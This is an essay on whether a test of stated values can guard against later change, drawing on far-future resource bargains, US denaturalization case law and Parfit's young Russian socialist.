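# Agents that sincerely pass a test of their values and later change

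## What a test of stated values can and cannot show

Screening for values means testing what a candidate cares about before giving it a share of power, rights or resources. States screen applicants for citizenship, churches have screened applicants for membership, and philosophers who write about the far future have begun to ask who should be left out of a bargain over its resources. All such tests share a weakness, because they take place on one day and the examiners are worried about what happens afterwards. A candidate can sincerely state acceptable values and later act on different ones.

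### Dividing the future

The far future is the extreme case, because the candidate may receive a galaxy and nobody may be able to take it back. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI powerful enough to give its owner control of everything a civilisation from Earth could reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. The welfarists could instead agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, choose those the ecologists care least about, such as insects, and keep some copies of everything to preserve diversity.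 Tomasik guesses that each side might then get 60 for certain.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a larger version of this case. Most people in the example want a recognisable, common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, and both groups get almost everything they want.

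Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) describes a law-abiding sect of humans who love making paperclips but are otherwise ordinary. He thinks a liberal society should tolerate them, and that strange values alone are no reason to deny anyone influence. He does not extend this to people who want to murder everyone, sadists who would use their own land as torture chambers, or people who demand to own suffering slaves. He then imagines the paperclip-lovers becoming the dominant group and asks whether they would remain good citizens once they no longer needed anyone's goodwill. He stipulates that they would, which is reasonable in a thought experiment about who should get the galaxies, but actual bargainers would have to find out whether it was true.

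In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls bargains like these moral trade, meaning exchange that the parties' different moral views make possible. In his example, Victoria, a vegetarian, starts giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty. In return Paul, who cares about poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally, gives up meat. Each thinks the world is better for the deal. Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria cannot see what Paul eats or be sure that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. The parties can at least address cheating by asking for receipts, calling off the deal, or putting money in escrow that a cheat forfeits.

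This arrangement only requires Paul to stop eating animals, not to care about them, and Victoria can check whether he has stopped. A test of values becomes attractive when checking later is impossible or pointless. If nobody will be able to police what a faction does with its galaxy, the other bargainers try instead to find out what it wants to do.

### Test, grant and later conduct

The candidate first passes the test, then receives the grant, meaning whatever share of power, rights or resources was at stake. Only afterward does it act with that grant, over a period that may last years or, in the cosmic case, billions of years.

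Much depends on whether the others can revoke the grant. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal between great powers that at first covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. The term is short partly because each side may be unsure how its own values will change. A drawback, also noted in the essay, is that a side that has grown stronger by the renewal date will get better terms. So a formally revocable grant may be impossible to take back if it makes the holder too strong.

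Distance causes a similar problem. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which is 110 million light-years across. The outermost galaxies would need 110 million years to send representatives and hear back. The congress could send inspectors, but a distant galaxy could destroy them, and it is not clear how anyone could prove that it had. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the universe is at the start, before the first self-copying probes leave. But for that agreement to work forever, minds that keep learning and changing for billions of years would have to reliably preserve their goals, which Tomasik thinks would be very hard to achieve.

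### Four candidates that pass

Suppose the bargainers admit any faction that does not want to create suffering minds. Four factions say they don't want to, so all four pass and each gets a galaxy. A thousand years later, all four galaxies are full of suffering minds. The outcomes look the same from outside, but the factions were quite different on the day of the test.

One faction lied when it said it did not want the suffering minds. This is misrepresentation, which means stating values or intentions that one does not hold at the time. The danger already existed when the faction was examined, so a better examination could in principle have found it. Examiners could have looked for private plans that contradicted the public statement, or watched how the faction behaved when it thought nobody was testing it. Its history might also have revealed the lie.

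Another faction used to want the suffering minds. Before the test, it arranged to lose that wish and get it back afterwards, perhaps by using a drug that wears off or a software timer. At screening it sincerely held the values it stated, so it would have passed even a test that read its current wishes flawlessly. The evidence was in its history, which included a convenient conversion shortly before the test, and in the mechanism set to undo that conversion.

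Tomasik quotes a well-known illustration in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed and knows what he would do after taking it. A sadist has the same kind of reason to refuse a permanent cure, and to accept a temporary one if doing so gains it a galaxy. A faction that now sincerely abhors suffering, and knows that a timer will restore its old values, should want to destroy the timer. If it knows and leaves the timer running, that counts against its sincerity. If it made itself forget the timer, its word on this point is no evidence, and the examiners have to find the timer on their own.

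The faction that drifted had no timer, since value drift is change that nobody planned, whether or not anyone foresaw it. On the day of the test this faction held the right values and had a clean record, so the examiners could have learned nothing about the later change from its present state or its history. They could have made a forecast based on how often similar groups in similar circumstances had changed. They could also have looked for ordinary mechanisms of change, such as long isolation or, in an AI, continued learning. Tomasik thinks galaxies out of contact with one another might inevitably diverge in their values. He also says moral opinion does not move like a random walk, so a forecast may include the direction of change as well as its size. A forecast can justify caution towards a whole class of candidates, but it cannot identify which of them will change.

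In the last galaxy nobody changed their mind. The founders hated the idea of suffering minds until they died, but their successors, the people or AI systems that took over the galaxy, did not. The examiners could test only the founders, but the outcome depended on the successors. The useful evidence would have been the rules for who chooses the next rulers and what the founders can require of them. The record of heirs in similar groups would also have helped with the forecast. When the candidate is a state or a church, succession is hard to tell from drift, because a country's prevailing values can change through births and deaths alone, even if no living citizen's values change.

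In all four cases, an agent's conduct can also go bad without any change in its values. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong), it would be wrong for a consequentialist to carry out their side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't hurt their reputation. Someone who thinks breaking promises is impermissible is a safer partner, as long as they keep that view. A test that covers only what a candidate wants for the world, and not how it regards its own promises, misses this risk.

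### Honesty, foresight and entitlement

An agent that enters a bargain and later behaves badly often did not deceive its partners, though they are likely to say it did. Their complaint combines three separate questions: whether the agent was honest, whether anyone could have foreseen the change, and whether anyone is entitled to hold it to its earlier values.

Whether a candidate was honest depends on what it believed on the day of the test and what the examiners asked. Suppose a faction had set a timer to change its values later. If the examiners asked only what it wanted, it told the truth. If they asked whether it had arranged to change and it knowingly said no, it lied about that, even if it was sincere about suffering. A candidate that expects to drift can be more forthcoming, saying that it means what it says today but thinks there is an even chance it will feel differently in a century.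 That answer would be admirably honest, but it would be a poor basis for an irrevocable grant.

Whether people could have foreseen the change depends on the evidence they had, and the examiners are as responsible for considering that evidence as the candidate is. If nine in ten comparable factions had changed within a century, those who permanently handed over a galaxy took a known risk and were not tricked. But a candidate who lied did deceive the examiners, even if no examiner could have caught the lie.

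Entitlement is a harder question, and answers about honesty and foresight do not settle it. Victoria and Paul agree that either of them can end the deal at any time, so neither has a complaint if the other walks away. Even when a contract is binding, Ord notes, the law does not force an actor to make a film he has signed up for; he risks losing money instead. A contractual claim covers what someone does or pays, but not what they value. It is weaker against successors, because they never signed anything. Forethought suggests that a tribunal might void early deals over future resources if a party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. It also raises the problem of distinguishing such a mistake from regret, since a faction whose values had changed would have reason to describe its regret as an early mistake.

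The change may also be an improvement. Suppose an assembly of slaveholders admits only people who respect the right to own human beings, and a candidate passes sincerely but becomes an abolitionist ten years later. Hardly anyone today would say that the assembly was entitled to hold him to his old views. So the fact that an agent once sincerely stated a value is not enough to justify holding it to that value. In the case of the galaxies full of suffering minds, the better reason to intervene is the suffering, which would be just as good a reason if no faction had ever taken a test.

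### A perfect test followed by drift

Suppose a perfect test catches every liar and every hidden timer, so that every faction admitted holds the right values on the first day. Suppose also that each faction has a constant 1% chance per year of permanently abandoning those values, through drift or through its successors. The expected share that still holds them after *t* years is 0.99 to the power *t*. That is about 50% after 69 years, 37% after 100 years, and 0.004%, or one in 23,000, after 1,000 years.

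With these numbers, the rate of drift soon matters more than the quality of the test. If 5% of the agents admitted had lied, the share that still held the tested values after 100 years would be 35% instead of 37%. Halving the yearly chance of drift would raise that share from 37% to 61%.

The 1% yearly chance of change is only an illustration, and it may not stay constant. For example, some factions could be more likely to change than others. If half of them never change and the other half have a 2% yearly chance, the average at the start is still 1%, but about 57% hold the screened values after 100 years and about 50% after 1,000. A test that could tell the steady half from the rest would be very useful. Some factions might also return to their old values, which would stop the share from falling towards zero.

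The rate of drift may also change over time. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing what is just. If that is right, the risk should fall as good conduct becomes habit. With a risk of 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second, 0.1% in the tenth, and so on, about 93% would still hold the screened values after 1,000 years. Carlsmith's doubt about dominant groups suggests instead that the risk rises with power. Proposals to stop drift by designing AI institutions to hold a bargain fixed aim for a rate of practically zero. That would be a form of lock-in, where some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change.

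Factions may also change together. If a single cause moves all of them at once, the expected share after 100 years is still 37%, but this now means a 37% chance that everyone has kept the values and a 63% chance that nobody has. One of Tomasik's suggestions is to settle every galaxy with a balance of factions so that they keep one another in check. That arrangement can survive if only some factions drift, but it fails if they all drift the same way.

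Over cosmic distances, even a tiny yearly chance that a faction will abandon its values can be too high. That chance would have to be about one in a billion for nine in ten factions to keep their values through a single round of the supercluster congress, which takes 110 million years.

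## How American courts tell a lie at naturalization from a later change of mind

In the example of the four galaxies, the reader knows which faction lied and which one changed later, but a judge has to work it out, often from things a person said or did years after the test. American courts have had practice at this because of naturalization, the process of becoming a citizen. Applicants swear allegiance to the United States, and the government can later sue to take the citizenship back, which lawyers call denaturalization. The government can win if the applicant swore falsely, but an applicant who was sincere and later had a change of mind committed no fraud and remains a citizen.

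### False promises and broken ones

Contract law makes the same distinction. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an English case from 1885, the directors of a company borrowed money from investors, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings and expand its business. They actually wanted it to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit because a person's intention, though hard to prove, is a fact like any other. The directors had therefore misstated a fact, even though they were talking about the future.

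*Insincere Promises* (2005), by the American law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass, is about this kind of lie. Someone who makes a promise normally implies that he intends to keep it. Suppose a builder takes a deposit and promises a new roof by June. If he never meant to build it, he committed fraud when he took the money. If he meant to build it but dropped the job in May for a better-paid one, he is only in breach of contract. The missing roof alone does not prove which happened.

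The customer can sue in both cases, but nobody can sue a citizen for breaking the oath of allegiance. Someone who swore it sincerely and lost all affection for the Constitution ten years later remains a citizen, although the criminal law still applies to them. The European Union can suspend a member state's rights for what it does after joining, without alleging that it lied to get in, but American law has no equivalent for a naturalized citizen's opinions. So a government that wants to be rid of such a person has a motive to argue that they lied when they took the oath.

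### A communist whose views stayed the same

That argument reached the Supreme Court three times in the 1940s. The first case was *Schneiderman v. United States* (1943). Schneiderman had arrived from Russia at about the age of three. He joined a communist youth league in Los Angeles at 16 and the party two or three years later. He became a citizen in 1927, swearing to support the Constitution and to renounce all foreign allegiance. He later ran for governor of Minnesota as the Communist candidate and became the party's secretary in California. The government sued in 1939.

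Schneiderman said his understanding of the party's principles had been essentially the same since he joined, so the dispute was over whether those views had been acceptable in 1927, not whether he had later changed his mind. The law required an applicant to have behaved for five years as a person "attached to the principles of the Constitution". The government had also accused him of hiding his party membership, but it did not press that charge in the Supreme Court. It relied instead on "illegal procurement", which means the applicant failed to meet some legal requirement at the time, whether or not he lied about it.

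The government's lawyers pointed to party documents that called for abolishing private property and setting up a dictatorship of the proletariat. Schneiderman testified that he hoped for socialism by democratic means and had never advocated violence. Nobody produced a statement of his that contradicted this, and the law in 1927 did not bar communists as such. Schneiderman won, and the majority held that a person can want sweeping changes to the Constitution and still be attached to its principles, since the Constitution contains a procedure for amending it. The majority also refused to treat party leaders' speeches as evidence of his beliefs.

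The lasting part of the judgment is its standard of proof. In an ordinary civil case, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. To cancel citizenship, the government needs evidence that is "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" and does not leave the issue in doubt. The justices required this much because citizenship is extremely valuable to the person who holds it, and because a court had already granted it after a hearing at which the government could have objected. The government therefore cannot make up for careless screening by revoking citizenship easily later.

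### An engineer who praised Hitler

The Supreme Court's *Baumgartner v. United States* (1944) came closer to the problem of value drift. Baumgartner had been a German army officer in the First World War. He moved to the United States in 1927 and worked for a power company in Kansas City. On 26 September 1932 he renounced his allegiance to the German Reich and swore to support the Constitution. The government sued almost ten years later, in August 1942, claiming that he had taken the oath with reservations.

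Plenty of evidence showed what he thought in the meantime. From 1933 on, witnesses heard him praise the Nazi government, call American democracy a "practical farce" and say the country would be better off if someone ran it as Hitler ran Germany. He gave admiring speeches to businessmen's clubs. His Sunday school pupils remembered that the lessons turned to Germany very often. When Dunkirk fell he said he was rejoicing, and the diary he kept from December 1938 was violently antisemitic.

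Almost none of this evidence was about 1932, when Baumgartner took the oath. The only direct evidence from before the oath was that in 1927, about two days into his job, he began telling his supervisor about the virtues of Hitler and the superiority of Germans. The trial judge asked him whether his attitude to the principles of American government was the same in 1932 as it had been ever since, and he said yes. But he was also professing loyalty at the trial, so he was not admitting that he had been a Nazi all along.

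The justices ruled unanimously for Baumgartner. Finding that he lied in 1932 would have required presuming that he already held his later views when he took the oath, and Justice Frankfurter's opinion called the logic of that presumption "at best dubious". Frankfurter also pointed out that Hitler was not yet in power in 1932. The government Baumgartner renounced was the Weimar Republic, to which an admirer of Hitler was unlikely to feel loyal. Germany's new strength later revived old loyalties in many emigrants, before even some long-established Americans understood what it meant, which could explain how a man who was sincere in 1932 came to sound like a traitor in 1940.

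Justice Murphy, writing for himself and three others, went further. He argued that citizenship does not come with a condition that the new citizen never say anything favourable about his old country, and that he is not "obliged to retain a static mental attitude". The oath tests the views a person holds on the day he takes it, and in Murphy's view citizens are free to change their minds later.

### An insurance man who was a Nazi throughout

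Two years later the Supreme Court (1946) decided *Knauer v. United States* the other way. Knauer had come from Germany in 1925 and took his oath on 13 April 1937. By then the required oath named the German Reich and declared that he swore "without any mental reservation or purpose of evasion". The words "purpose of evasion" seem to cover planned reversion as well as lying, since a person who has arranged to take back a promise intends to evade it.

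Knauer's case differed from Baumgartner's mostly in the dates of the evidence. In 1931 Knauer told a new immigrant that America needed a party like Hitler's. He visited Germany in 1934 and came back boasting that he had met Hitler. That winter he collected money for a German government relief fund and sent it to the consulate in Chicago. In 1935 and 1936 he tried to get a local federation of German societies to accept the swastika flag. In 1936 he took part in meetings of the German-American Bund, a Nazi organization in the United States, and enrolled his young daughter in its youth movement. He joined the executive committee of a Bund front organization less than two months before his oath.

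After the oath, Knauer continued the same activities with more authority. He became the dominant figure in the front organization and helped recruit skilled workers to work in German industry. A woman who had taken a job with the local Bund leader to gather evidence testified that Knauer and her employer sent Hitler a birthday greeting promising "blind obedience". When she reminded Knauer that he was an American citizen, he told her citizenship was "a good thing to hide behind".

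Justice Douglas conceded in the majority opinion that many of these items would prove little on their own. Defending German-Americans could be meant to protect a minority, and many native-born Americans were slow to see what the Nazis were. Even membership of the Bund was not enough to prove fraud. But the evidence from before, around and after Knauer's naturalization in April 1937 all fitted one pattern, so the judges did "not have to guess" whether he had a change of heart afterwards. Hitler was also in full control of the Reich by the time Knauer claimed to renounce it.

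Knauer's conduct after the oath made his earlier conduct easier to interpret. Someone who gives money to a German winter charity may only be kind, but someone who gives the money and later works with the German consul to recruit workers for Germany probably had political motives. The later conduct also ruled out the possibility that Knauer had been a Nazi until 1936, sincerely given up Nazism for the oath and never returned to it. It would not have been enough by itself. Against Baumgartner, the government had only later evidence and tried to guess his earlier views from it, whereas against Knauer it had evidence from both before and after the oath.

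### How soon is too soon?

Under section 1451(c) of title 8 of the United States Code, some later conduct counts as evidence of a citizen's attitude at naturalization. The rule applies to people naturalized after 24 December 1952 who, within five years of naturalization, join an organization that would have disqualified them as applicants, such as the Communist Party or a group that advocates overthrowing the government by force. Joining is *prima facie* evidence that the person was not attached to the principles of the Constitution on the day of naturalization, so a citizen who offers no evidence to the contrary can lose citizenship as if they had lied.

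This presumption is narrower than the one the Supreme Court refused to make against Baumgartner. It applies to joining an organization, not to talk, and expires after five years. The idea behind the time limit is reasonable, because people don't usually reverse their deepest political commitments in a few months. But how much weight a judge should give to someone joining that soon depends on how often sincere people change that fast and how often liars reveal themselves that early.

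An illustration with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose 5% of new citizens lied about their allegiance and 95% meant it. Of the liars, 40% join a forbidden organization in the first year, 60% do so within five years, and 2% join in the tenth year. Sincere citizens change their minds and join at a rate of about 1% a year. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a person who joined had lied:

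| What the court learns | Share of liars who do this | Share of sincere citizens who do this | Chance that the person lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in the first year | 40% | 1% | 68% |
| Joined within five years | 60% | 5% | 39% |
| Joined in the tenth year | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Joined in the first year, during a political upheaval | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| Joined in the first year, and went to its meetings before the oath | 20% | 0.02% | 98% |

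In the first row, the liars contribute 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and the sincere contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so the liars make up 68% of the total. That would be enough to win an ordinary civil case. Courts do not attach a percentage to "clear, unequivocal, and convincing", but a 32% chance that the person was honest surely leaves the issue in doubt.

The five-year row supports the statute less. On these numbers, most people who joined within five years had been sincere, because sincere citizens far outnumber liars. The result also depends heavily on the share of new citizens who lied. If only 1% did, only 29% of those who joined in the first year would have lied.

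The row about political upheaval roughly matches Frankfurter's point about Germany in the 1930s. When an outside event changes many people's minds at once, a quick change is no longer good evidence of a lie. The last row resembles Knauer's case. It assumes that half of the liars and 2% of the sincere had gone to meetings before the oath, and that attendance was unrelated to whether they joined later. The second assumption favors the government too much, since a sincere person who had once been curious about the organization would be more likely than others to join it later. Still, evidence from before the oath is clearly much stronger than a short delay after it.

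A liar who knows the statute can avoid the presumption by waiting five years and a day, so it will apply to liars who don't wait that long and to sincere citizens who changed their minds within five years.

### Revocation in 2025 and 2026

Current law allows denaturalization on two grounds: illegal procurement of citizenship, and procurement by concealing a material fact or by wilful misrepresentation. The hidden fact is usually a crime or a false identity, and most cases today do not concern political beliefs. Eurasia Review's *Justice Department Denaturalizes Two People Who Gained U.S. Citizenship* describes the case of Vivian Chike Obichere, who obtained an American passport in a citizen's name in 1992. Years later, at her own naturalization interview, she swore that she had never used that name. A court can check an answer like that against a passport file without having to determine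 what she privately believed.

The number of cases has changed. In a memo of 11 June 2025, *Civil Division Enforcement Priorities*, Shumate (2025) told the Justice Department lawyers he heads to use their enforcement powers to advance the administration's policy objectives. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ memo sets Civil Division enforcement priorities*, the denaturalization priorities include national security threats, war criminals, gang members and people who committed major fraud. The broadcaster WHIO quotes another category from the memo, "any other cases" that the division thinks important enough to pursue.

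Filings stayed low for the rest of that year. TRAC (2026), a research organization that collects immigration data, found eight civil suits in all of 2025, compared with a historical average of 0.6 a month. It then found at least 15 in May 2026 and 18 more in early June. The Justice Department (2026) itself counted 123 civil complaints between 20 January 2025 and 3 August 2026. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced another 40, which it had filed between 21 August and 2 October.

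Those two figures add up to 163, though neither covers the middle of August. According to CBS News' *U.S. planning aggressive expansion of denaturalization push*, the government had planned to file at least 250 cases in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. The same article puts the number of naturalized citizens at about 24 million, so the government has sued roughly one in 150,000 of them since January 2025. From 1990 to 2017 it filed an average of 11 cases a year.

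Counts for earlier administrations differ. Nakamura, in *Justice Department ramps up denaturalization push with 12 new cases*, cites federal authorities for an average of 16 cases a year under President Biden. Good Morning America's *Trump has moved to denaturalize more citizens* (2026) counts 24 civil complaints in Biden's whole term. Nakamura's figure may be higher because it includes criminal prosecutions, which can also lead to revocation. Every count shows a steep rise in 2026.

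A later event can provide valid evidence of an earlier lie, as one case from the October announcement shows. Yusmary Shirley Duran Mejia became a citizen in 2018, and prosecutors charged her with conspiracy to launder money in 2019. According to the Justice Department, she admitted in the criminal case that she had joined the scheme before she became a citizen. The admission matters because the date of the charge proves nothing about 2018, just as Baumgartner's diary proved nothing about 1932. If she had joined the scheme after becoming a citizen, she could still have gone to prison, but the crime would not have shown that she lied to get her citizenship.

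### For and against wider use

The government argues that people should not keep what they got by lying. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, calls citizenship one of the nation's highest privileges and says that applicants must obtain it honestly. Shumate says the campaign will restore trust in it. There is also evidence that the government brought few denaturalization cases in the past because it made little effort, not because fraud was rare. El Observador's *Report Highlights Sharp Rise in Denaturalization Lawsuits* (2026) recounts how officials digitized old fingerprint cards and reviewed about 2,000 naturalizations by hand. They believed that about 1,600 of these people had concealed information and obtained citizenship unlawfully. By May 2018 they had referred 89 to the Justice Department. If the officials were right about even half of the 1,600, most of the frauds they had already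 found went unpunished, which is unfair to applicants who told the truth and were turned down.

The older objection is that revocation makes naturalized citizens second-class. Justice Rutledge raised it in his dissent in Knauer's case, which Murphy joined. He accepted that the evidence could support a finding that Knauer had lied, but he worried about other naturalized citizens, because no court could strip a native-born American of citizenship for the same reasons or by the same procedure. He thought the government should at least have to provide the safeguards of a criminal trial. Native-born citizens never took the test and so cannot have cheated on it, which justifies having some rule against fraud. But this doesn't answer Rutledge's complaint about procedure, since a person facing a short jail sentence would get protections that a person facing the loss of citizenship does not.

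The fraud rule does not formally make citizenship conditional on opinion, as Baumgartner's victory shows. But when the alleged lie is about allegiance, most of the evidence will be things the person has said. A naturalized citizen who knows this has a reason to keep quiet that a native-born citizen lacks, even if they were sincere and would win in court. Frankfurter gave this as a reason for demanding strong proof. A high standard of proof reduces the danger, though being sued is frightening and expensive whoever wins.

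TRAC's review found that the suits filed in May and June 2026 appeared to rest on serious unlawful conduct, which does not fit the charge that the government is punishing opinions. According to El Observador, TRAC is concerned about what could come next. On the naturalization form, applicants must say whether they have ever committed a crime for which nobody arrested or convicted them. In some places speeding, fishing without a licence or walking a dog off the leash can count as a crime, so an applicant who forgot such an incident and answered "no" may have given a false answer. A court would still have to decide whether the false answer was wilful and material.

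I think selective enforcement is a more serious threat to free opinion than a return to trials about allegiance. If a large share of naturalized citizens have some false answer on file, officials can choose whom to sue, and the catch-all category in the memo gives them wide discretion. They could pick someone for their politics without mentioning politics in the complaint. The published cases contain no evidence that officials have done this, and a federal judge must approve every revocation. But the judge's job is to decide whether the answer was a lie, and a citizen singled out for an opinion might well have lied.

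Some of the policy's effects do not depend on the government winning cases. Columbus (2025), in *What to Make of the Justice Department's Denaturalization Initiative*, predicted that the policy would terrify some naturalized citizens without cause and discourage other immigrants from applying. Immigration officials have pushed to refer up to 200 potential cases a month to prosecutors, and Mariam Masumi Daud, an immigration lawyer whom Nakamura interviewed, objects to such numerical targets. A monthly target rewards officials for finding more liars, but not for deciding that someone had honestly changed their mind.

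## The young Russian who expects to lose his ideals

If Baumgartner was sincere in 1932, he could hardly have known how he might feel about Germany eight years later, and nobody asked him. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who does expect his values to change and tries to do something about it. The man first appears in the paper *Later Selves and Moral Principles* (1973) and again, slightly altered, in the book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

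A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist. He wants her to regard the husband who then asks for her consent as only his "later self" (in the book, his "corrupted later self").

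She promises. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document. He also says he releases her from her promise, which raises the question of whether he can.

The young man sincerely holds his ideals but expects to lose them. He uses a commitment device, an action taken now that removes or penalises a later choice, so that his new values will make no difference. The faction with the hidden timer, by contrast, arranged for its old values to return after the test.

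### Earlier and later selves

Parfit thinks a person's survival over time consists in bodily and psychological links, which come in degrees. Most people assume that any future person must be either them or someone else, but he thinks this is true only of how we use the words. A psychological link, or "connection", holds when someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait.

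There may be thousands of connections between a man today and the same man yesterday. Parfit calls two days strongly connected if they share at least half as many connections as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. A chain of strongly connected days is enough for what he calls continuity, and continuity can make an old man the same person as a boy he hardly remembers being. Suppose each day keeps 99.98% of the previous day's connections (an invented figure). Every day is then strongly connected to the next, but after 20 years only about 23% of the original connections are left.

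Parfit finds it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self when the connections have become weak. He compares this to saying that medieval England came to an end, which marks a large change but doesn't mean that a new kind of object appeared. In the same way, the young socialist and the middle-aged landlord are still one person.

The weakening can still matter morally. Parfit imagines a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at 90 that, at 20, he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the old man may no longer deserve punishment. He also finds it plausible that a promise binds someone less when little connects them to their earlier self who made it.

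### Why the husband may be unable to release his wife

Normally the person who receives a promise can waive it, and adding "even if I ask you to" to the promise does not change that. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

The rule that people can waive promises made to them has exceptions. A smoker who made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes cannot cancel the promise by begging for one, and Odysseus could not cancel his instructions while he was tied to the mast and the Sirens sang. Parfit explains these exceptions by saying that addiction or extraordinary temptation impairs a person's judgement. He stipulates that the wife does not think this has happened to her husband. If she also accepts the normal rule, she can think her promise still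 binds her only if the man releasing her is in some sense not the man she promised. On this view, the young man ceased to exist when he lost his ideals, and nobody can waive the promise on his behalf, just as nobody can waive a promise to a dead friend to look after his children.

Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes the wife's belief more plausible, not that it proves the belief true. He also considers the worry that people will claim to be a new self whenever it suits them. A man who robbed a bank this morning can say that a past self did it, but nobody has to believe he means it. The wife, by contrast, loves the young man she married and feels she would be betraying him. These feelings show that she is sincere, but she could still be wrong to think that the man he has become has no right to release her.

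A real wife might not need a theory of selves to refuse him. A man who stands to lose vast estates has a strong motive to find socialism unconvincing, so she could refuse because she thinks the money has biased his judgement.

### Beck's objections

In *Parfit and the Russians*, the philosopher Simon Beck (1989) grants Parfit his rules about promising but argues that they do not produce the result Parfit wants. If only the self who received a promise can waive it, because promises attach to selves, then no self can bind another by promising. Yet the young Russian has signed away land that a later self would inherit. Beck thinks he may give away only what he inherits while he is still a socialist, in which case he would never ask to revoke the gift.

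This treats the document as a promise, which it isn't quite. Somebody has to carry out a promise, but the land will pass to the peasants even if the later self does nothing. Similarly, a father who leaves his house to charity disappoints his children without promising anything on their behalf. But the father owns his house, and the young Russian does not yet own the estates. If the middle-aged man is separate enough from him to lose the right of release, the young man is giving away somebody else's inheritance. The unfairness Beck identifies is real, but it concerns property more than promises.

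He also points out that the wife has aged about 20 years, and Parfit says he remembers little of his own life 20 years earlier. If the husband has become a new self, she may have become one too, and then she is no longer the woman who promised. Parfit partly answers this when he introduces the example, by supposing that the person who receives the promise changes much more than the person who makes it. In discussing punishment, he also thinks that changes of character matter more than lost memories.

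But a husband who has lost his socialism still has many of his memories, habits and plans. Beck says the wife made her promise to her young husband, not only to the socialist part of him. On a view where everything comes in degrees, she should still have some obligation, and he should still have some right to release her from it. Parfit offers no way to weigh these against each other, and Beck says whether they cancel out is "anybody's guess".

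Beck's last objection, which is close to a joke, is that the usual marriage vow ends when a spouse dies. If the husband's change of ideals is like a death, his wife is now a widow, and the document requires the consent of a wife. No court would accept this, because the law treats the husband as the same person throughout. The document still affects him for the same reason. The young man's plan works best if the law treats the middle-aged man as the one who signed, while his wife treats him as somebody else. This is not a contradiction, since law and morality can use different standards, but he has picked whichever one suited him.

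### One man who may change his mind

On the ordinary view, the middle-aged man is the same person who asked for the promise, so he may waive it however much he has changed. This view need not rest on a deep fact about identity. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that even if Parfit has shown there is no such fact, a person would still have practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent as whoever will occupy her body later. The Russian's life suggests some of these reasons, since in middle age he has to live with the marriage, debts and reputation that the young man made for him. It would be odd if he took over all of these but lost the power to release his wife from her promise.

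The young man wanted the promise to protect him from his own change of mind. The drawback of the ordinary view is that he can cancel the promise once he has changed his mind, which is just when he needs it. That may be a limit on what promises can do.

He could have avoided the problem, though, by asking his wife to make the promise to the peasants instead. Only they could then have released her from it, whatever view of personal identity one takes. Parfit's argument is needed only because the young man had her make the promise to him.

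### A zealot who becomes a moderate

Suppose now that the young man is a religious zealot. He will inherit an estate whose tenants belong to a faith he hates, and he signs a document that will evict them all when the estate becomes his. He expects comfort and travel to soften him, so he arranges that the document can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to withhold it. By the time he is due to inherit, he has become tolerant, and he begs her to let the tenants stay.

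Parfit's argument applies equally to the moderate. The ideals were essential to the young man he once was, his connection to that earlier self is just as weak as the Russian's, and the self who received the promise no longer exists. If the Russian cannot release his wife from her promise, neither can the moderate, yet hardly anyone would want the moderate's wife to keep hers.

The strength of the connections measures how much someone has changed, not whether he got worse, so calling the later self "corrupted" does not help. The young man's own opinion is of little use either. Parfit notes elsewhere in the book that a person who thinks some future belief will be better justified has in effect adopted it already. Anyone who firmly holds an ideal will therefore tend to see its loss as a decline, and a zealot would call his later, moderate self corrupted as confidently as the young socialist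 would call his own later self corrupted. Such forecasts are sometimes right, and Parfit mentions poets who choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. But people also grow wiser, and he thinks that assuming decline is generally no more likely to be justified than assuming growth, or the reverse.

One part of the argument still holds after the reversal. Perhaps the moderate cannot waive the promise, but his wife can still have a stronger reason to break it, as she would if she had promised a dying man to evict families. Parfit's argument is about who may release her from the promise, not whether she should keep it. Readers who want the Russian's wife to refuse may mostly want the peasants to have the land. If the young man had arranged to spend his fortune on a huge statue of himself, fewer people would insist that she had to keep her promise.

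The young man's choice may also wrong his later self. Parfit says future selves are like future generations, since they have no vote and cannot defend themselves. He uses this to argue that a boy who starts smoking wrongs the man who may die of it, but the argument applies just as well to a young man who gives away his middle-aged self's estate. *How Should We Treat Our Future Selves?*, a chapter that develops a moral theory of prudence, proposes a "right to an open present", the later self's claim to pursue her own principles of action.

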